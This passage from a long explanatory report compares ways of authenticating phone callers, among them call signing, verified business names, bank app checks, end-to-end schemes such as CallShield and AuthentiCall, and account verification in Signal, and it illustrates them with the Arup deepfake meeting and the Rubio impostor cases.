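France's cut-off rule also works as a border block for landline numbers, because a spoofed call from abroad normally arrives without a valid signature. In principle, this gives France the main benefit of the British system and some protection against domestic spoofing. But that protection depends on companies refusing to sign numbers they haven't checked, and Arcep's enquiry suggests that some sign them anyway.

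Critics also say that blocking creates no record of identity that other measures could use. In Britain, investigators still have to trace a suspect call one company at a time, and some companies keep call records for only a few days. Signatures would speed up tracing for domestic calls. They would also support verified business names, which are of little use if anyone can spoof the number they are attached to. The identity record is the strongest reason to pay for signing, even though Arcep has still had to investigate the whole industry with signing in place.

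The complaint that blocking pushes fraudsters towards real local numbers also applies to signing, since a rented number can carry a valid signature. Having to use real numbers still makes fraud harder, because impostors must obtain them and can no longer make the victim's phone display the name of a relative or bank.

Border blocking is the better first step for a country that has neither system and receives most of its scam calls from abroad. It works as soon as one large company adopts it, and it doesn't depend on foreign carriers being honest. Signing becomes more useful once fraudsters move to domestic routes, but only if the regulator punishes companies that sign numbers they haven't checked.

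## Verified business names on incoming calls

A verified number means little to people who don't know whose number it is. Phone companies can now also send a business's name, its logo and the reason for the call. Businesses will pay for this because they want people to answer, so verified names may spread faster than plain signing did. But somebody has to check each name, because a false name can mislead people more than a false number.

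Older caller ID can display names too. Anna's phone company looks up the caller's number in a database and shows whatever name it finds. Phone companies and caller-identity firms told the FCC that these databases are out of date, contradict one another and contain misleading names that some callers have planted. A spoofer who displays Riverside Clinic's number may also get the clinic's name on Anna's screen.

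### How Rich Call Data works

Rich Call Data (RCD) puts the name in a signed token that travels with the call. Wendt and Peterson (2025), in *Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension for Rich Call Data*, set out the format, which the IETF had been drafting since 2016. The main additions to the token might look like this for the clinic:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| nam | Riverside Clinic | Name to display |
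| icn | A web address | Where to fetch the logo |
| rcdi | A hash | Fingerprint of the logo file |
| crn | Appointment reminder | Reason for the call |

Before anyone signs this token, somebody should check that the clinic exists and has the right to use the name and logo. Wendt and Peterson recommend such a check but leave the method to others. ATIS's standard for phone companies requires it and allows a name only on calls that qualify for A-level attestation. The clinic's phone company could do the check itself or use a specialist firm.

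The phone company can then add the name to the token that carries the number and attestation level, and sign them together. When the call arrives, Anna's phone company verifies the signature, the number and the time as usual. It also downloads the logo and calculates its hash. If someone has replaced the clinic's logo with a bank's since the check, the hash won't match and the company must treat the logo as unverified. The name can still pass because it is in the token.

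Anna's company then sends the details to her phone. The standard doesn't specify how the phone should display them, and phones already differ in how they show a plain A-level mark. According to the FCC, a tick may appear while the phone rings, during the call, only in the call log, or not at all.

### Letting the clinic sign for itself

The clinic can also sign the name itself if it has a delegate certificate from the phone company that assigned its number. The clinic's phone system puts the name in a token and signs it with the secret key that matches the certificate. If the clinic makes its calls through another company, that company can check the token and rely on the name in it when signing the call.

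The certificate can also limit what the clinic may sign. Suppose it permits only the name "Riverside Clinic" and the hash of the approved logo. A thief who broke into the clinic's phone system could make calls in the clinic's name but not in a bank's, because Anna's phone company would reject a token with any other name. If the issuer restricts the name but not the reason for the call, the thief could still give the reason as "Urgent: unpaid bill".

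A separate information service can also sign a name for a phone number, identifying itself as the source. The signed token describes the number rather than a particular call, so a fraudster could copy it into a call that spoofs the number. Wendt and Peterson therefore forbid using the name unless another token shows that the number is not spoofed.

RCD fails wherever STIR/SHAKEN fails, including on non-IP equipment. In TransNexus's August 2026 sample, about a third of calls arrived with A-level attestation. Only those calls could have carried a verified name under the ATIS standard, even if every caller had wanted one.

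### Branded calling services

Several companies already sell name displays as "branded calling". MarTech's *Branding phone calls improves customer trust* describes TransUnion's version, which can show a company's name, logo and location, a short message and a tick. Twilio's shows a name, a logo and a reason for the call. Hiya and TNS sell similar services. In September 2025, the wireless industry's trade group, CTIA, announced that its own service would launch on Verizon's network.

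The FCC could not tell how much these services use RCD and how much they use private methods. TransUnion describes sending the name separately from the call, so that the recipient's phone company can retrieve it. This should avoid the problem of old equipment along the route, but it works only if the recipient's phone company takes part. *BVI* (2026), a paper on verifying callers' claims about who they are, objects that branded calling improves the call display only within one operator's domain.

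| | Older name database | Rich Call Data | Proprietary branded calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the name | A database the recipient's phone company consults | The caller's phone company, or the caller with a delegate certificate | The business, through the service it pays |
| How the name arrives | Lookup by number | Signed token sent with the call | Varies by service |
| Main weakness | Wrong names, and real names on spoofed calls | Lost on non-IP equipment | Limited to phone companies that take part |

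### Why businesses pay for names

Unlike plain signing, branded calling mainly benefits whoever pays for it. A clinic that buys the service gains if more patients answer its calls. It doesn't have to wait for the whole industry to adopt the system, because each large carrier that displays the clinic's name makes the service more useful.

MarTech reports that Juniper Research expects the number of branded calls worldwide to grow from 1.5 billion in 2024 to more than 50 billion in 2029, which would mean doubling every year. Although this is a market forecast, there is real commercial interest in branded calling.

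The same incentive attracts fraudsters, and the fee is unlikely to deter them. The check on the customer is therefore the main protection, but the firm doing it may earn money only if it approves the customer. Some firms have a further conflict of interest. Hiya, for example, makes an app that warns people about spam and also sells branding to businesses that want people to trust their calls.

Private callers have no comparable reason to pay. Anna's sister doesn't need a logo to persuade Anna to answer.

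### Whether people answer more often

The largest claims come from sellers of branded calling. TransUnion says that customers are up to 105 per cent more likely to answer a branded call. In a survey by TNS, 73 per cent of people said they would answer if they saw the caller's name, 76 per cent if they also saw a logo, and 78 per cent if they saw the name, logo and reason for the call. If these answers are a guide, the name matters much more than the logo, but people often don't act as they say they will in surveys.

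University researchers have found smaller effects, though they tested authentication marks rather than commercial branding. Sherman, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Going to Answer That?*, showed 34 people simulated incoming calls on a phone. Participants accepted 35 per cent of calls from unfamiliar numbers on an ordinary screen and 42 per cent on a blue screen with the words "Authenticated Call" beside a tick. The researchers describe the difference as significant in the paper's text but not in its table of results.

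The effect varied with the caller.

| Unfamiliar caller | Accepted on an ordinary screen | Accepted with the authenticated mark |
|---|---|---|
| A city and state instead of a name | 29% | 38% |
| "Harold Rogers", with a number like the participant's own | 42% | 50% |
| "Veranda Gardens", apparently local | 44% | 54% |
| "Ashford Loans", from another area | 25% | 27% |

The mark seems to have helped callers whom people were already inclined to answer. It barely helped the loan company, perhaps because participants were sure who was calling and didn't want to talk to them.

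Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *I used to live in Florida*, tested call labels in conditions closer to ordinary life. They installed an app on the phones of 27 people and sent each of them 36 mock calls over two weeks. Participants answered 40 per cent of calls labelled "Verified Caller ID", 24 per cent of those with no label, and 28 per cent of those shown on a plain blue screen with no verification label. The difference between the verified label and the blue screen was not statistically significant, so some of the label's benefit may have come from the colour.

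TransUnion also says that as many as 88 per cent of businesses' calls go unanswered, which leaves 12 answered in every 100. The 105 per cent increase that TransUnion claims would raise that to about 25. The relative increase that Munyaka and colleagues measured would raise it to 20, and the one that Sherman and colleagues measured would raise it to about 14. Both studies were small, and their participants knew that the calls were part of a test.

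*Who's calling?* (Callegaro, McCutcheon and Ludwig, 2010) reports a randomized experiment that tested different caller ID names on Gallup's survey calls. It found initial evidence that a displayed name can remind people of a brand they know and make them less suspicious that the caller is selling something. This effect would help a well-known bank more than a small clinic.

### What people think a mark means

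A mark that makes people answer calls is useful only if they understand it. *Characterizing User Comprehension in the STIR/SHAKEN Anti-Robocall Standard* (2021) reports on a survey of 806 people and interviews with 20. Participants had difficulty understanding the different marks, which led them to behave in ways the designers had not intended.

People may read a mark as a judgement on the caller's honesty, although a spammer can have a verified number. Munyaka and colleagues also showed call screens to 143 people online. When a call was labelled "Verified Caller ID", 52 per cent thought it "extremely unlikely" to be spam, compared with 35 per cent for a call without a label. Only one of the 31 visually impaired participants gave that answer for the labelled call, so the label may mean less to people who rely on a screen reader.

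*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes a similar problem in a test by Edwards and colleagues, who put a green circle and the words "Verified Number" under the caller ID. The label helped people decide to trust a call but didn't help them work out what the caller wanted.

A familiar name can lead some people to answer even a call labelled as spam. In the online survey, 9 per cent of participants said they would answer a call labelled "Spam" if no name appeared, compared with 25 per cent if one did. Participants had been told to imagine that they knew the people and businesses named, since a well-prepared impostor would use a name the target knows. When Sherman and colleagues showed focus groups a possible spam call from "Mom", 9 of the 17 people who saw it said they would answer, one of them because "it's my mom".

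A verified name is therefore valuable to honest businesses and to anyone who can obtain one falsely. A missing name could also expose an impostor, but only if Anna remembers that her bank's name normally appears and treats its absence as a warning. She has little reason to do so while old equipment and incompatible services keep removing names from genuine calls.

### The FCC's verified-name proposal

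In October 2025 the FCC proposed that any phone company that shows an A-level mark must also show a verified name, because it was concerned that people would take the mark alone as a sign that the call was lawful. The name could be that of a person or a business, and the phone company that originated the call would have to take "reasonable measures" to verify it.

The rule would not require a phone company to show the mark or the name. TransNexus' *FCC adopts proposed rules for presentation of caller name* advises companies to remove both when they distrust the company that signed the call. That is sensible, but a company could also comply by removing every mark, and the FCC asked whether some companies would do this.

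False attestations are the most serious objection. A phone company that gives an A to a number it hasn't checked may be no more careful about the name, and evidence from the US rollout suggests that such companies are common. In comments that the FCC quoted in May 2026, TNS warned that bad actors will look to start their calls where protections are weakest. One careless company could then let them display a bank's name on the phones of other companies' customers.

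Much depends on what counts as a reasonable check. The FCC asked whether a phone company could rely on customers' contractual promises to use only names and logos they are entitled to use. Lingo relied on a similar promise about phone numbers before the New Hampshire robocalls.

The FCC also considered requiring a check of the caller's name before a call could get an A. This would make the A more informative, but many signing companies sell to resellers and don't know who the callers are. They would have to stop giving an A to those calls, including legitimate ones, until they found a reliable way to get the callers' names.

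When the FCC first asked about such a rule in 2023, CTIA, Verizon and others in the phone industry said it was too early and wanted more time to gain experience with RCD. That objection is weaker now that the IETF has finished its standard. Cost is also less of a problem than under a general mandate, because a small company could avoid the expense by not showing marks.

The choice between RCD and proprietary services is harder. The FCC asked whether to require RCD, which any phone company can adopt, or to accept other systems if they work together. Firms that sell proprietary services have little reason to display names for a competitor's customers. If the FCC let these services stay separate, the clinic might have to pay several firms to reach all its patients. But a strict RCD requirement could shut out services that deliver names over old equipment.

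Some callers need to hide their names. A domestic violence shelter may not want its name to appear on a phone that an abuser can see. Under the ATIS standard, the recipient's phone company must not pass on rich call data (RCD) if the caller has asked for privacy. This protects the shelter, though people may be less likely to answer its calls.

Ordinary callers raise smaller difficulties. Family members often share an account in one person's name, and some of them are children. Other people go by a nickname. When a Deaf person calls through a relay service, the phone might show the caller's name or the relay centre's. The FCC asked about all these cases and suggested a generic label for private calls. Limiting the rule to businesses would avoid most of these problems and lose little protection, since Anna's friends and relatives are usually in her contacts.

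In May 2026 the FCC still described the rule as a proposal. It is unclear whether the agency has acted on it since.

### Asking the bank's app

A bank can confirm its own calls through its app, without help from any phone company. Monzo, a British bank, shows in its app whether its staff are on the phone to the customer, so a customer can check during a call from someone claiming to be from the bank. Employees of Commonwealth Bank in Australia can confirm a call by sending a message to the customer's app, using a system called CallerCheck.

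These checks have two advantages over a name on the screen. First, they work during the conversation, whatever number the caller displays and however good the cloned voice is, whereas branded calling, as *BVI* points out, stops when the person answers. Second, if a bank records all its calls in the app, the message "we are not calling you" is strong evidence of fraud. A missing verified name is weaker evidence, because a genuine call can easily arrive without one. The bank's records must include calls by its contractors, or the app will wrongly label some honest callers as impostors.

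Anna still has to think to check the app while somebody is telling her that thieves are emptying her account. The impostor may say that the app is out of date or that the thieves have taken control of it. In principle, an accomplice could also ring the bank and pretend to be Anna while the impostor is talking to her. If the app then showed that the bank was on the phone to Anna, it would seem to confirm the impostor's story. The bank could reduce this risk by showing in the app who started the call and the employee's name.

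It is unclear how many customers use these checks or how much fraud the checks prevent. The checks also suit only organisations whose apps people already have. Anna is unlikely to install an app for every clinic, school and delivery company that might ring her.

### A relative on an unfamiliar number

None of these methods would protect Anna from an impostor who imitates her sister's voice and withholds the number. Some honest callers withhold their numbers, and Anna doesn't expect to see a logo when her sister calls. Her sister also has no app that would show Anna whether she is really the one calling.

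Verified names for private callers would help only a little. If the impostor called from a phone registered to someone else, Anna might see a stranger's name, but the impostor could claim to have borrowed the phone.

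## Authentication between two phones over any network

Anna could expose someone imitating her sister if the sisters' phones shared a secret and used it to verify each other during calls. Engineers call this end-to-end authentication because it relies on the two phones, or the two people, not the companies that carry the call. Researchers have built several prototypes for ordinary phone calls, and in June 2026 Google began adding a simple version to Android phones. These checks usually need some preparation at both ends, which is largely why most calls still go without one.

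### A secret exchange hidden in the conversation

CallShield, which Rabhi and colleagues presented in January 2026, sends its authentication data as a watermark in the call's audio, so it needs neither an internet connection nor help from a phone company. The watermark carries one bit per 40-millisecond frame, or 25 bits a second. Unlike the watermarks in synthetic speech, this one shows that the caller's phone holds a secret key.

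Suppose Anna and her sister have stored the same key on both their phones. When her sister calls, the phones exchange four messages:

1. The sister's phone hides a short start signal in her speech.
2. Anna's phone answers with a 128-bit challenge, made up of a fresh random number and an identifier for the session.
3. The sister's phone combines the challenge with the key in a one-way calculation and sends back a 128-bit reply.
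4. Anna's phone does the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a short signal to finish.

An attacker who runs the CallShield software still cannot calculate the reply without the key, and the fresh challenge stops the attacker from reusing an old reply. The design doesn't cover an attacker who has stolen the key, controls the phone network or takes over a call already in progress.

An impostor can also leave out the start signal. Anna's phone then treats the call as unauthenticated, like a call from anyone who doesn't use CallShield. She is protected only if she knows that her sister's calls normally pass the check and becomes suspicious when one doesn't.

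### Why the check takes about a minute

The challenge and reply together contain 256 bits, which would take just over ten seconds to send at 25 bits a second. But at the watermark's normal strength, about 8 per cent of bits arrive wrong even on clean audio, and a single wrong bit spoils the reply. The software therefore expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits, which lets the receiving phone correct up to 55 errors per message, compared with the 41 or so expected on average.

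| What the phones send | Bits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Start and finish signals, with error correction | 62 | 2.5 |
| Challenge and reply, with error correction | 1,022 | 40.9 |
| Patterns that mark where each of the four messages begins | 60 | 2.4 |
| Total | 1,144 | 45.8 |

A run that succeeded at the first attempt took 54.8 seconds. Nine of those seconds are probably the fixed delays that the team added to help the phones find the start of each message. The paper's average of 63 seconds matches the average for runs that needed three attempts, so most checks on a clear line should finish a little sooner. The slowest run took 106 seconds.

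Anna's speech carries the challenge and her sister's carries the reply, so each of them may have to provide about 20 seconds of sound. An impostor could easily ask for money within that time. Shorter messages would speed up the check, and an impostor would still have only about one chance in four billion of guessing a 32-bit reply. If the challenge and reply were both 32 bits long, with the same proportion of error correction, the whole check would take about 24 seconds, though error correction is less dependable on short messages.

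### Success rates on simulated phone lines

Rabhi and colleagues tested CallShield on recordings of real American phone conversations, adding delays and distortions in software. They did not send the speech through a phone network or codec. The table shows how often the whole exchange succeeded. In the two lower rows, the distortion affected a fifth of the signal.

| Condition | First attempt | Up to three attempts, same watermark strength | Up to three attempts, stronger watermark each time |
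|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 86.4% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| High frequencies removed | 70.0% | 85.6% | 98.2% |
| Only a middle range of frequencies kept | 62.2% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

Error correction helps, since only 67 per cent of much shorter 16-bit messages arrived intact without it. If errors had fallen at random, only about 26 per cent would have survived, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain stretches of audio. Many failures occurred during silences and long, low vowels, which leave little sound in which to hide the watermark.

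Errors that come in bursts are harder to correct because one burst can use up the whole allowance of 55. Lost packets cause such bursts on real networks, so CallShield would probably do worse there than in these tests. The paper lists error bursts as a problem for future work.

### Tones and data connections

The idea of authenticating a call through its own sound is older than CallShield. *AuthLoop* (Reaves, Blue and Traynor, 2016) adapted TLS, the protocol that lets a browser check a website's identity, and sent its messages through the voice channel. The adapted protocol took about nine seconds, compared with the roughly 97 seconds ordinary TLS would have taken over the same channel. A related patent, *Practical end-to-end cryptographic authentication for telephony over voice channels*, describes encoding the data by switching between frequencies.

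AuthLoop lets an organisation such as a bank prove its identity to a customer, but it doesn't authenticate the customer to the bank. The bank presents a certificate, so the two don't need to share a secret beforehand. Reaves and colleagues chose to send the authentication data as sound because many places and devices lack a dependable data connection, and because they expected few phone companies to adopt a system that required changes to their networks.

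A year later, most of the same team decided that enough phones had at least a slow data connection. *AuthentiCall* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2017) leaves the conversation on the phone network and sends the authentication over mobile data or Wi-Fi. Users first prove to a central server that they control their phone numbers, and receive certificates for them. When Anna's sister calls, the two phones exchange certificates and signed messages through the server before Anna answers. This makes the call take at most 1.4 seconds longer to connect.

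AuthentiCall also checks that nobody has replaced the speech in transit. The phones calculate a digest from broad features of the sound and compare digests over the data connection, because an ordinary hash would fail whenever the network recompressed the speech. Normal network processing changed 10 to 20 per cent of the digest's bits, while substituting different speech changed 48 per cent on average, about as many as expected for two unrelated recordings. With a threshold between these levels, AuthentiCall detected 99 per cent of altered audio, and a typical user would get a false alarm about once in six years.

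AuthentiCall is far quicker than CallShield and protects more of the call, but it needs a data connection and a trustworthy server. Wang and colleagues report that neither of the earlier systems had a full trial on the phone network. They say that AuthLoop ran between computers and that AuthentiCall's Android app connected only to its server over the internet.

### Checking a number by calling it

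A phone can also check a displayed number by contacting it, without certificates or stored keys. Wang and colleagues call their version Caller ID Verification. If Anna's sister calls, Anna's phone puts the call on hold before ringing and places a second call to the displayed number. It replaces its own caller ID on the second call with a random four-digit code (the "spoofing against spoofing" of the paper's title), then hangs up before anyone can answer.

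The sister's phone receives a missed call from, say, 4821, and sends those four digits back over the original call as keypad tones. Anna's phone then rings and shows the number as verified. If an impostor had spoofed the sister's number, the code would have gone to the sister's phone, and the impostor would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

This method could solve the problem that gateways have with roaming customers. If Anna rings home from Spain, a call to her mobile number reaches her there, so her phone can return the code even though the US gateway has no information about her. A business that displays its main number on calls from many desks can also pass the check, if its switchboard forwards each code to the right desk.

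Wang and colleagues built prototypes for internet, mobile and landline phones and timed each combination 15 times by day and 15 times by night.

| Calls between | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Two internet phones, fastest method | 4.7 seconds |
| Two landlines | About 13 seconds |
| Two mobile phones | About 20 seconds |
| A landline and a mobile phone, at worst | 29 seconds |

The caller has to wait, but the person called doesn't notice the delay because their phone hasn't rung yet. Much of the delay on mobiles came from restrictions on Android apps. The test app couldn't read keypad tones directly, so the phone had to play them through its loudspeaker and pick them up with its microphone. The team also couldn't change the caller ID on mobiles and landlines, so those prototypes sent the code as tones too. Phone companies could avoid both problems by running the check in their own networks.

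An impostor can avoid the check in the same way as with CallShield, by not signaling that their phone supports the method. Anna's phone then makes no test call and shows the number as unverified. Anna can prevent this for people she knows by marking their contacts as supporting the check, so that her phone always tests their numbers.

The method also assumes that nobody can intercept calls to the number. Criminals who persuade a phone company to move the sister's number to their own SIM card would receive the code and pass the check. The fastest version depends on a false caller ID, which rules like those in France are making harder to send.

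### The version on Android phones

Google's *fake call detection* resembles this method but replaces the second phone call with an encrypted message. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) explains that when one of Anna's contacts calls, the contact's phone silently sends hers a confirmation over RCS, the successor to text messaging. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, Anna's phone contacts the phone that really has that number. If that phone replies that no call is in progress, Anna's screen shows a warning and advises her to hang up.

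Anna gets strong evidence of an impostor if her sister's phone replies that it isn't making a call. CallShield can't provide this, because a missing start signal may mean only that the caller doesn't use the software. But the warning depends on getting that reply, so a fraudster who spoofed the sister's number while her phone was switched off for a flight would probably not trigger it.

Google began releasing the feature in June 2026, starting with its Pixel phones, and it is on by default. As Android Authority's *Google's got an easy new way to keep you safe* (2026) points out, the feature doesn't depend on the phone companies, but both people have to use Google's apps for calls, messages and contacts. Lynch and colleagues give no figures for how reliably it detects spoofed calls.

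Google offers a similar check for banks. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone automatically checks with the bank's app. If the app can't confirm the call, the phone hangs up, according to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*. This improves on apps that customers have to open themselves during a suspicious call, because they don't have to stay calm or remember to check. However, with the automatic check, a gap in the bank's records could cut off a genuine call instead of just mislabelling it.

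### Passphrases and calling back by hand

A family passphrase works like CallShield's shared key, except that a person remembers it. Calling someone back on a known number is a manual version of Wang and colleagues' method. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* recommends passphrases for colleagues as well as families, though a phrase the whole office knows is much more likely to leak.

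There is little good evidence on how many families have a passphrase, or how often one has stopped a fraud. A family that has one may also fail to use it. Scammers called Jennifer DeStefano and used an AI imitation of her 15-year-old daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping. The deception ended when she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip. She later told a US Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a distressed relative to check who they are, according to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*.

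A passphrase helps only if somebody asks for it, and a convincing emergency makes asking feel unkind. In a survey by McAfee, which sells security software, 51 per cent of Americans said they would reply to a voice message that seemed to come from a friend or relative who needed money, though replying is not the same as paying.

An impostor can also prepare for the question by pretending to be too badly hurt to think, or by having a "police officer" take over the phone. A frightened parent might say the phrase first and ask whether it is right. A genuine relative could fail the test by forgetting a phrase the family agreed on two years ago.

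Asking a caller ordinary questions is a poor substitute for authentication, because a question tests identity only if the person asking already knows the answer and an impostor doesn't. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) includes an interview with a woman who had posted online that two of her cats were missing. A caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed veterinary clinic, which asked for more than $780 for surgery. She questioned the callers, and "they had the perfect answer" every time, but she had no way to check what they told her.

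Her husband called the real police, who told him it was a scam, but she had already lost the money. His call exposed the fraud because he didn't use a number the callers had given him. Google's help page advises bank customers to use the number on their payment card or the bank's website.

Calling back is harder when the supposed caller is a relative. A daughter who is in class or on a flight won't answer, and the parent may take her silence to confirm that she is in trouble. An impostor who claims to have lost their phone has already explained why calling the usual number won't work. Calling a second contact, such as the friend she is travelling with, can help.

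Older people may benefit most from agreeing on these habits. In a February 2026 poll, 21 per cent of people aged 60 or over who had encountered scam attempts said that some scammers had posed as a friend or relative, compared with 6 per cent of those under 30 (AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026)). The question covered texts and online messages as well as calls, so the poll doesn't show how many of them heard a cloned voice.

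### Stolen phones and substituted voices

Most of these checks authenticate a phone or a number, so they can't distinguish the owner from a thief who has the unlocked phone. The table compares this case with an attack on the network, in which someone replaces the caller's speech with a clone after the check has succeeded.

| Check | Thief calls from the caller's unlocked phone | Clone replaces the speech in transit |
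|---|---|---|
| CallShield | Thief passes | Not detected |
| AuthentiCall | Thief passes | Usually detected |
| Wang and colleagues' test call | Thief passes | Not detected |
| Google's check on contacts | Thief passes | Not detected |
| Passphrase | Thief fails without the phrase | Not detected |
| Calling back by hand | Thief passes by answering in a cloned voice | Not detected |

AuthentiCall loses its advantage if the cloned voice enters the call before the phone calculates its digest. A thief could hold the sister's phone next to a laptop running a voice converter, and the digests at both ends would match because both would describe the cloned voice. Only the passphrase would then help Anna, provided her sister hadn't saved it on the phone.

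These failures matter less than they may appear to in the table. Stealing an unlocked phone requires someone to be near the victim, and replacing speech inside a phone network takes unusual skill or access. A fraudster who clones voices from abroad and calls hundreds of families can do neither at that scale. Hijacking a number is more practical from a distance, but CallShield protects against it better than a test call does, because its key stays on the original phone when the number moves to another SIM card.

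### How strangers could share a key

CallShield assumes that the two people have already exchanged a key safely, which is easy for sisters who see each other. Each pair needs its own key, so a family of six would need 15. A bank could set up a key when a customer installs its app, and Riverside Clinic could do so at a patient's first visit. Such keys would cover many of the people and organisations that impostors impersonate, but not a hospital that calls Anna for the first time because her sister has had an accident.

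Two phones that have never been in contact can create a secret key during a call. Each sends the other a number derived from its own secret, and both calculate the same key, which an eavesdropper can't work out. But someone who controls the line could set up a separate key with each phone and pass the conversation between them. The protocol in *Exchanging Keys with Authentication and Identity Protection for Secure Voice Communication* (Krasnowski, Lebrun and Martin, 2022) guards against this with signatures and a short code that the two people compare. The codes would differ if someone had set up separate keys.

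Comparing codes aloud depends on recognising the other person's voice, so an interceptor who could clone both voices live might read out the code each person expected. A more basic problem for strangers is that the caller may be the impostor. With no interceptor, the codes match and the line is secure, but this doesn't confirm the caller's identity.

Anna needs a third party to vouch for a stranger's identity. *An Architecture for Security and Privacy in Mobile Communications* lists certificates, introductions through trusted contacts, and help from the phone network among the options. A certificate for a phone number, like AuthentiCall's, would show that the caller controls that number, but Anna would still have to find out whether the number belongs to the hospital. Verified business names are meant to solve that problem.

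Phone companies could handle part of the authentication. Dock's *The future of caller authentication* describes a pilot by the industry group GSMA and the operator Telefónica in which Telefónica gives customers a digital credential that proves they own their number. Customers keep the credential on their phones and present it to call centres. This protects companies from people posing as their customers, and the reverse arrangement could let a company prove to a customer that it owns its number. In both cases, the two sides would again rely on a phone company.

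### Why so few calls have these checks

Most end-to-end checks work only when both people have them. If one phone in five had CallShield, and people called each other at random, only one call in 25 would be between two phones that had it. So the first users would gain almost nothing unless they persuaded their families to join. Banks can start more easily, because one bank can add the check for all the customers who already have its app.

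Phone software is another obstacle. An app needs access to call audio to hide or read a watermark, and Wang and colleagues had to use hidden system functions just to control two calls at once on Android. A small developer can't build a dependable product on such functions. Google can build one because it makes both the operating system and the calling app, which probably explains why its check reached the public while the university prototypes did not.

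Phone companies have little reason to support an end-to-end check. It would help their customers, but it would cost money and, in the United States, Canada and France, would not replace their legal duty to sign calls. Wang and colleagues argue that running their check inside the network would be cheaper than STIR/SHAKEN because it needs no certificates. That may be true for a country without call signing, but companies that have already paid for signing would be paying for a second system.

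Google's check avoids most of these obstacles because it comes with software that many people already have. Lynch and colleagues write that Google's calling app is the default on most Android phones and that other manufacturers can build the same check on the open RCS standard. Unless Apple does so, the check won't work on calls to or from iPhones. It also applies only to numbers saved as contacts, so a caller who imitates Anna's sister's voice from an unfamiliar number would get through without a warning.

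## Identity in calling apps and video meetings

Calling apps and meeting platforms identify people by their accounts, and many can encrypt calls so that even the company running the service can't listen in. But an impostor can open a new account in someone else's name, or invite a victim to a meeting full of fake colleagues. Encryption doesn't prevent either attack, because it keeps others from listening in but doesn't verify that callers are who they claim to be.

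### The Arup meeting

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message about a "confidential transaction". It seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, according to Dezeen. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that the sender invited the employee to an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six other people. The employee had doubts but set them aside, according to Fortune (2024).

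Everyone else in the meeting was fake. The fraudsters had used publicly available footage to imitate real staff, the South China Morning Post reports. The false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. The employee sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud after contacting headquarters.

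Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police told reporters that the deepfake videos in the case were pre-recorded and involved no interaction with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Many other accounts describe a live deepfake. *Shaking the Fake* (2024), a paper on detecting face swaps, attributes the loss to "real-time deepfake techniques". The police account is more credible because it comes from the investigators. It also fits the behaviour of the supposed finance chief, who did nearly all the talking and left abruptly. The fraudsters also held one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff, and it is unclear whether those were live.

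If the police are right, the case shows that a recording can deceive a victim who believes that senior colleagues are present and has little chance to speak. It would then be poor evidence of how convincing live face swaps are.

### The false Marco Rubio on Signal

In mid-June 2025, someone created an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The display name looked like an email address but wasn't a working one, according to an NBC News report cited by ASIS International.

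*Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) cites a State Department cable. According to the cable, the impostor left two voicemails and sent a text inviting a third target to talk on Signal. No published account describes a live call, so the AI imitation of Rubio's voice may have been recorded in advance, as in the Arup case. The impostor might have spoken live if someone had replied.

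The cable's writers thought the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. Goldman (2025) reports that there was no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone. Fortune reports that the State Department warned all its embassies and consulates. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that the department suggested staff also warn their outside contacts about fake accounts.

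### How apps connect keys to accounts

Nothing suggests that the impostor broke Signal's encryption or accessed Rubio's real account. The encryption protects a connection between two accounts, and its checks are designed to detect anyone who gets between them.

Suppose Anna and her sister both use Signal. Each sister's phone creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to Signal's server. When Anna calls, her phone gets her sister's public key from the server and uses it to set up the encryption. A dishonest server could supply an attacker's key instead. The attacker could then decrypt the call, listen to it and pass it on to her sister.

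Signal calculates a 60-digit safety number from both callers' public keys. If the number is the same on both phones, nobody has substituted a key. The callers can compare the digits, or scan a code from each other's screens when they meet. WhatsApp offers a similar check.

The safety number changes if a thief registers Anna's sister's account on another phone, but it may also change when her sister buys a new phone. The app can warn Anna of the change, but most changes are harmless, so she has little reason to investigate.

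Key transparency automates much of this work. WhatsApp and Apple both introduced versions of it in 2023. The company records every account's public keys in a log and builds a Merkle tree from the entries, so that one short hash covers the whole log. The check then works as follows:

1. Anna's phone confirms that the key it received for her sister is in the log.
2. Her sister's phone looks up its own entry and raises an alarm if it finds a key that she didn't create.
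3. Outside auditors check that the company hasn't secretly rewritten old entries.

To deceive Anna, a dishonest company would have to put the false key in the log, where her sister's phone could find it, or show the sisters different versions of the log. Phones or auditors can detect differing versions by comparing the hashes they receive.

None of this would have exposed the false Rubio. The impostor's account had a valid key, and a log would have listed it correctly. If a foreign minister had compared safety numbers with the impostor, the numbers would have matched, because nobody was intercepting the conversation. The only false part was the display name, which Signal lets users choose for themselves.

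A minister who already had Rubio's real account as a contact could have noticed that this one was new. But the impostor could explain that by claiming to have changed phones, and a minister who had never used Signal with Rubio would have had no earlier account to compare it with. Foreign ministries could exchange lists of official accounts in advance. For everyone else, the safest course is to ask the person whether the account is theirs through a channel it didn't supply, such as a known phone number.

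### Codes that people read aloud

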